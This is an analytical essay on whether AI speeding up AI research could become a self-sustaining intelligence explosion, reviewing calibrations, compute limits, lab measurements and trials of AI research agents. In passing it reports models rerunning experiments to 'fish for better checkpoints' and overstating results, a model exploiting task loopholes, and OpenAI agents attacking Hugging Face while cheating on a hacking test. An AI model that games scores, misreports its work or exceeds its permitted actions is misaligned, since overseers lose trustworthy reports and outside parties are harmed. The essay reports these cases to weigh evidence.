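| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Product |
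|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| × 2.5 (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| × 3 (pretraining, as in the calibration) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| × 3.5 (whole process) | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| × 10 (whole process) | 2.10 | 1.18 |

If the yearly gain is tenfold, the loop is already self-sustaining. Estimates for the whole process seem the better match, because the ECI tests finished models. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were also growing tenfold a year, the return would be back to 1.

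The fourfold speed-up is the weakest number. It comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and question framing of an earlier survey on how Anthropic's staff used its models, and noted that people are bad at judging such effects. The figure also measures only how much faster people work, which is just part of research. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, making it four times faster raises the total only 1.6-fold, and the product falls to 0.19.

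Averaging over 16 points may understate how strong the loop is now, because early models contributed almost nothing to research and most of the speed-up probably came late. If all of it came in the last eight points, each added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

Better algorithms may also be unable to replace computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, so a laboratory with better algorithms but no new chips might gain less than the calibration implies. Data may be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining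 data may give a one-time boost, but that AI could help produce the data for later stages of training.

AI may also be good at improving only some algorithms. If the low-level code that runs a model uses chips at 50 per cent of their capacity, an AI that rewrites it perfectly can double its efficiency, but nobody can double it again. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

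Together, these uncertainties allow the product to be anywhere from about 0.2 or less to somewhat above 1. The calibration shows what laboratories need to measure, but it is weak evidence that the loop cannot sustain itself.

### Whether chips for experiments are the limit

A laboratory could soon have far more AI researchers than it has chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

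Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for a laboratory whose AI can replace its researchers but whose number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

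Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If firms buy much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are easy to substitute. By this method, σ was 2.58, well above 1. But larger models need larger experiments, so they made a second estimate that replaced computing power with the number of experiments each firm could run at close to the size of its leading models. That estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

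The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a firm buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. σ is then 2 if the input is measured in raw computing power. If the leading models now also take 100 times as much computing power to train, a full-size experiment has become ten times more expensive relative to wages, yet the firm runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0 when the input is measured in experiments.

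Whitfill and Wu could not tell which description is right, and their data were too poor to help. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. No firm publishes how much computing power it uses for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of possible full-size experiments, one of the two quantities they were comparing, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

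Better records might not be enough, because no laboratory has yet had a huge surplus of researchers. AI might also become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Such an experiment would be expensive, but it seems to be the only good way to find out.

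### The gap before and after automation

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find a self-sustaining loop more plausible, largely because they consider a later stage, when AI can do all the research itself. In their analysis, whether the loop sustains itself then depends on whether the returns to software research exceed one.

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency currently raises research effort by 0.56 per cent, because people and experiments still account for much of that effort. If AI did all the work and chips for experiments were not a limit, the figure would be at least 1 per cent, as in the copying argument, and whether acceleration sustained itself would depend only on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at almost exactly 1, and the estimates in the table fall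 on both sides of 1. Full automation could therefore be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but it would be close. Eth and Davidson also consider the objections that finding better algorithms may take ever more computing power and that new systems take time to train.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion.

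Cunningham and colleagues describe another method that gives a gap of that size. Older research suggests that one more ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running those AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. If the share is a tenth, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. If the share rises to a half, each point adds 7.5 to 15 per cent, and the upper figure is almost at the threshold.

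No laboratory publishes that share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it has been rising fast. Naam's figure may well describe the loop in mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2028. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, also doubts that the loop will run away. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he grants that superhuman coding assistants are setting up a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier. But he is unsure which tasks models will master next outside coding and operating computers, and he doesn't think it is certain that they will keep accelerating progress by themselves. His view fits a loop below the threshold, where AI makes research much faster but each round of gains leads to a smaller one.

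Even if software improvements alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, they could do so in combination with other feedback loops, as in Davidson and colleagues' model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to speed up chip factory construction as well. Each extra loop makes an explosion easier to sustain but slower to start, because chips and factories take longer to change than code.

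### Anthropic's doubled pace

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had increased. Its main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

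METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have got a one-time benefit from training its models to reason at length before answering, and got it later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this kind of training, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Epoch AI estimates that the overall trend sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Anthropic's models showed no such change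 until late 2025.

This objection is serious, and METR partly agrees with it, since it thinks factors other than AI's help played a larger role in late 2025. The trend is also consistent with the objection. A self-sustaining loop should make progress keep accelerating, but nostalgebraist sees a single jump in speed at each company, with roughly steady progress before and after. However, gradual acceleration could easily be missed in a year of noisy scores.

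Even if METR is right about the cause, the pace could have doubled without a self-sustaining loop. The product of 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would eventually roughly double the pace. The finding does count against the view that AI's contribution is still negligible.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusual set of measurements, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss is low if a model gives a high probability to each word or word fragment that comes next in a text it has not seen. The loss equals the logarithm of perplexity, or log-perplexity.

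*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the slower rate raises the typical probability a model assigns to the right answer by about 2 per cent a year, and the faster one by about 17 per cent.

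The sevenfold figure is high in large part because earlier progress in pretraining was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of text was small.

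LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when the company solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. Roughly calculated, nine months at the faster rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, and the two years before that lowered it by about 0.04. Spread evenly over the 33 months, the fall is about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate.

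gw's account seems at least as likely as one in which AI caused most of the change. It could also be tested. A backlog of delayed research would soon run out, so the loss should go back to falling slowly in 2027, while a strengthening loop would keep it falling fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the opposite of a slowdown, and thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

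### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve but explained that loss is an incomplete guide, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

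Loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI points, the difference is worth about 30 times as much training compute by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion.

In 2026 the reverse problem appeared, as loss improved much faster than measured ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend, while two indexes of capability, the ECI and the MCI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The indexes also have flaws, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI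 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

Kaplan's criticism therefore makes the sevenfold acceleration poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, because whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on what finished models can contribute to research. It also means that the flat years from 2023 to 2025 were no evidence of a slowdown. Progress had moved to another stage of training, and it could do so again.

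Loss would be more informative if companies also published the computing power used to train each model, since a bigger training run lowers the loss even without better ideas. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November shows a steep drop in loss and a clear jump in capability. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Outsiders had assumed much larger training runs, so better methods probably explain more of Anthropic's progress than they thought.

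Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, because he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He reasons partly from AI's success in fields where a computer can check the answers. Computers can also check some AI research, such as making a program run faster on the same chip, but they are much less able to check choices about which new designs to test.

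## How well AI does research by itself

Many critics accept that AI excels at tasks where a computer can score every attempt, but doubt that it has the judgement to decide which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them. Several groups tested this in 2026 by having AI systems do research on their own.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if their benefit from each further gain in efficiency did not shrink too fast, as it might if data on practical work ran short. They call this clean split a strong simplification, and think a narrow acceleration could also include coding and much of mathematics, because results there are easy to check.

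Poor judgement could therefore limit AI in two ways. If only work outside AI research requires judgement, self-improvement could keep accelerating while the economy lagged behind. If AI research requires it too, self-improvement would stall after a period of rapid growth.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power. AI can improve the methods that use 80 of them, but the other 20 depend on design choices that only people make well. Halving the 80 cuts the total to 60, so efficiency rises by 67 per cent. The next halving adds 50 per cent, the one after that 33, and the fifth only 11. If each halving arrives much sooner than the last, progress will look explosive for a while. But efficiency cannot rise more than fivefold until somebody improves the methods that use the other 20 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as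 running finished models more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

### Research with a score to improve

AI does well when it has a score to improve and can test ideas quickly and with little computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten common faults of language models to fix, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked how the model's test scores changed, and tried again. The agents shared their results with one another. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on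 each idea.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents' methods also improved scores on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all the methods were equally good, random variation would put the best of 150 scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four scores, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would be only about 1 standard deviation above it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether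 the agents or the researchers have better ideas, though it is good evidence that repeated trial and error beats a single educated guess.

It may not matter for self-improvement whether gains come from insight or trial and error. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version then scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

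A score is not always enough, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a technique for post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing it. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous assessment that ignores how much Sol's technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

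Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical experiments until they got a higher score by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check everything the models reported, which reduces the benefit of delegating research to them.

Epoch AI then tried newer models, whose training data probably described the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI struggles both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. This complicates the critics' objection, because the models fell short even with a score to aim at. The test also covers only one task, which the researchers who invented the human method happened to solve. A fairer comparison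 would include the human teams that tried and failed to improve post-training.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that have no score, taken from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and chips for experiments. It had to write a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agent's work on a six-point scale, giving the persona paper a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

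The agents did all the engineering, including debugging the rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. AI also does well on software engineering tests. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on one of these, SWE-Bench, close to the highest score the test can meaningfully measure.

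The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled those the human authors started with. Things went wrong after the first experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on little evidence, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

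Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. But bias is less likely to explain such clear rejections than borderline ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the team gave it one of the questions. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the limited version, its result may understate what the model could do.

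### Choosing between ideas

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could bring rapid progress, because laboratories could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers. In about 15 rounds of the agents' self-review, the AI reviewers never accepted either of the two papers. Both papers were bad, however, so the reviewers might have rejected a good one too.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Safety researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the raters were confident and the scores were far apart. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-rated proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and almost all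 the others were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 also did much better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, where guessing would get nine. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, which seems like something training could correct. The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and the filtering.

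Other studies from November help show what the models lack. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared papers that people published in 2026 with more than 90,000 research proposals that six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper, so these were probably not opportunities that people had overlooked.

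Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found that models choosing a project's next step differ in consistent ways from the researchers who worked on it. For instance, the models lean towards scaling up or generalizing the result. Trehan and Chopra do not assume that the researchers were right. A model that disagrees with researchers could in principle have better taste, though the expert reviews in *IdeaTaste* suggest that this is not yet common.

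Models may be able to learn research taste from examples. In *TIGER* (2026), a model trained on one doctoral researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's choice between two ideas 77 per cent of the time, and a model trained on another's ratings predicted that person's choices 80 per cent of the time. Each model predicted the other researcher's choices about 75 per cent of the time. Models trained on ratings by AI systems predicted the two researchers' choices only 46 to 67 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore had tastes in common that the AI systems did not share, and a model could learn them. But two researchers are a small sample, and an idea that researchers like may still fail.

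### Why proofs are different

AI has done far better in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Quantum Insider reported in November that an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Later that month OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

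Finding proofs like these requires choosing which intermediate results to aim for and abandoning the ones that don't help. So either AI has a good deal of research judgement, at least in mathematics, or it can make up for poor judgement by trying many more approaches.

When results can be checked reliably, an AI can succeed by trying many things. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99 per cent chance of including a correct one, and a checker that never makes a mistake will identify it. If the checker also accepts one in 20 incorrect attempts, it will on average approve about five correct results and 250 incorrect ones, which somebody still has to tell apart.

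Results in AI research are often hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that such research can contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss. The agents in the Kirgis trial had a similar problem, because they treated a few weak experiments as proof that an approach would fail. People had chosen the question for these agents, just as they had chosen the problems AI solved in mathematics, so that doesn't explain why AI did better in mathematics. The agents in the trial had no reliable way to find out whether they had answered their question.

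Testing an idea also takes more computing power and time in AI research than in mathematics. A failed proof uses up only the computing power that the AI used to work on it, while a failed training method also uses up an experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents needed half an hour on one chip for each test, so 3,000 chip-hours would be enough for 6,000 tests. A method whose benefit appears only after a week on 1,000 chips needs 168,000 chip-hours for a single test, and that test takes a week however fast the AI thinks. The result is also less conclusive than a proof, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

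Some AI research, such as making a program run faster on the same chip, does resemble mathematics in these respects. AI would probably take over this part first, which is how a growth spurt would begin.

### Whether judgement will remain a bottleneck

The best evidence for a lasting bottleneck is that models have become much more capable without a matching improvement in judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Earlier in the year, *AstaBench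 update spring 2026* (Ai2, 2026) found that GPT-5.5's strength in coding and data analysis did not carry over to whole scientific projects.

The gap could also plausibly persist because research decisions are harder to train on. Laboratories can train a model on millions of checkable problems, but nobody has millions of examples of research decisions, and it may take months to learn whether one was good. Chen and colleagues expect automated safety research to slow down for this reason, because harder faults may appear only during days of work. A small amount of human judgement could then limit the whole process, like a weak link in the economy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Those decisions may well determine what all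 the others are about.

However, AI has overcome several supposed limits quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. When the test launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even in games it could solve, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI software that preserves its reasoning between moves, and 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Either score is a huge improvement, but research projects usually lack the clear sign of completion that players get at the end of a level.

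Contests in AI training are more relevant. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, without internet access. The most striking result was the gap between models, both in choosing experiments and in running them and interpreting noisy results. Fable 5 was among the leaders. If stronger models choose better experiments, at least one kind of research judgement is improving along with general ability. But none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. In a similar contest, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 led both at speeding up the training of an image classifier and at exploiting loopholes in the task.

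AI's performance on ordinary research work has also risen quickly. Anson Ho of Epoch AI had earlier tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task he set. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 per cent on average on a wider set of the organisation's tasks, including planning research projects.

Together, the trials give good reason to doubt that AI could run a laboratory alone today. They are weak evidence that it never will, because most of them tested models that have since been replaced, and *TIGER* suggests that developers have only begun to train for taste. Otherwise leading models scored near chance on *TASTE*, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that judgement will improve automatically along with other abilities.

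How much AI's poor judgement matters depends on how AI advances. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. If it is mostly improving scores, AI could take over most of the work while its judgement was still poor. People can also supply the judgement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic already appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For it to compound for long, either AI has to take over the decisions that people still make, or those decisions have to matter less than the critics think.

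## What people who doubt a singularity still worry about

Someone who doubts that AI progress will run away can still think AI is dangerous. Cal Newport (2026), a computer scientist at Georgetown University, says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old futurist "trope". He still wants outside intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic, because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless.

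Newport's main example is a summer 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. He says OpenAI had removed restrictions from the agents and contained them poorly because it was desperate to do well on the test. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than extinction.

Newport's dismissal of recursive self-improvement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but his complaint about recklessness doesn't depend on that dismissal. He also concedes that OpenAI may have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares to the public. In that case, the recklessness could continue even if everyone at the company stopped believing in superintelligence.

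Jones worries that AI could do great harm by breaking a single weak link, for example by hacking the financial system. The production formula from his work with Tonetti shows why. Suppose ten tasks are essential, the economy completes one unit of each, and σ is 0.5. Making one task infinitely productive raises output by 11 per cent. Cutting that task to a tenth of its level lowers output by 47 per cent, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers output by 91 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody repairs the broken link, so the real damage would depend on how quickly people could restore it or work around it.

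### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most influential view that combines doubt about a singularity with concern about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They mean that AI will change the world over decades, as earlier technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it. They divide the process into four stages:

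1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: a person or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through the economy as organizations change how they work.

The singularity hypothesis is mainly about invention. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly, but argue that each stage after invention has its own speed limit. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

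Turning a method into a product can also take a long time. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better cars collected better data, but they took over two decades because each version had to be safe enough for public roads. Many organizations depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

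The evidence on adoption is mixed. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20 per cent used personal computers within three. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, opening a chatbot now and then costs far less than buying a computer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that fast uptake suggests weak barriers, while the lack of economy-wide effects may mean that organizations are slow to make use of AI, or that productivity is following a J-curve, staying low while firms reorganize and rising later. Unlike the electric motor, advanced AI might also speed up its own adoption by adapting to each workplace and learning on the job.

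Slow adoption is a sound objection to the economic version of the singularity hypothesis but a weak one to I. J. Good's version, because an AI laboratory can use its own models without persuading anyone else to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so how fast methods improve matters much less. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during an experiment rather than after a customer had adopted a product.

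Criminals don't have to wait for slow institutions either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and argue separately that the outcome of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability. For years, free programs have been able to find security flaws far faster than people can, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

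### Which risks come first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks come from people and companies using it for their own ends. These risks include inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press, and heavy job losses in particular occupations. They call the risk that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question.

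The asteroid comparison seems to favour taking AI risks seriously. Astronomers urgently studied the asteroid because of a 2 per cent chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want more research on AI risks. But a risk can be speculative in their sense and still deserve priority until someone has ruled it out.

Thorstad draws a similar conclusion from his argument that sustained runaway growth is improbable. He quotes a panel of AI researchers who complained about a tendency to dwell on radical outcomes, and he suggests concentrating on better-evidenced problems such as biased systems, opaque decisions and disrupted labour markets. This matters for charitable spending, because the singularity hypothesis has helped to move money from global health towards preventing AI catastrophes. It also matters for windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share profits above some very high level.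 Thorstad thinks these clauses are still worth having, but are much less urgent if nobody is about to make runaway profits.

He also examines what happens to the argument that AI might destroy humanity. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version, superintelligence arrives so fast that a single project gains control of the world before anyone can respond. Without a singularity, Thorstad says, people who make this argument have three further things to explain:

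- how an AI could take control when rivals and governments have time to react
- how an AI without vastly superhuman abilities could cause a catastrophe on that scale, which even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would not
- why people should act now, when later generations will be richer and better informed

The first two demands are reasonable, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't come close to meeting them. Whether the third is reasonable depends on how long the wait is. If AI became as good as the best human researchers over five years of fast but steady progress, this would not be a singularity by Thorstad's definition, but it would happen too soon to leave the problem to a later generation.

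### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's abilities will. But they now say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay stressed continuity with the past and said that keeping control would not require drastic policies.

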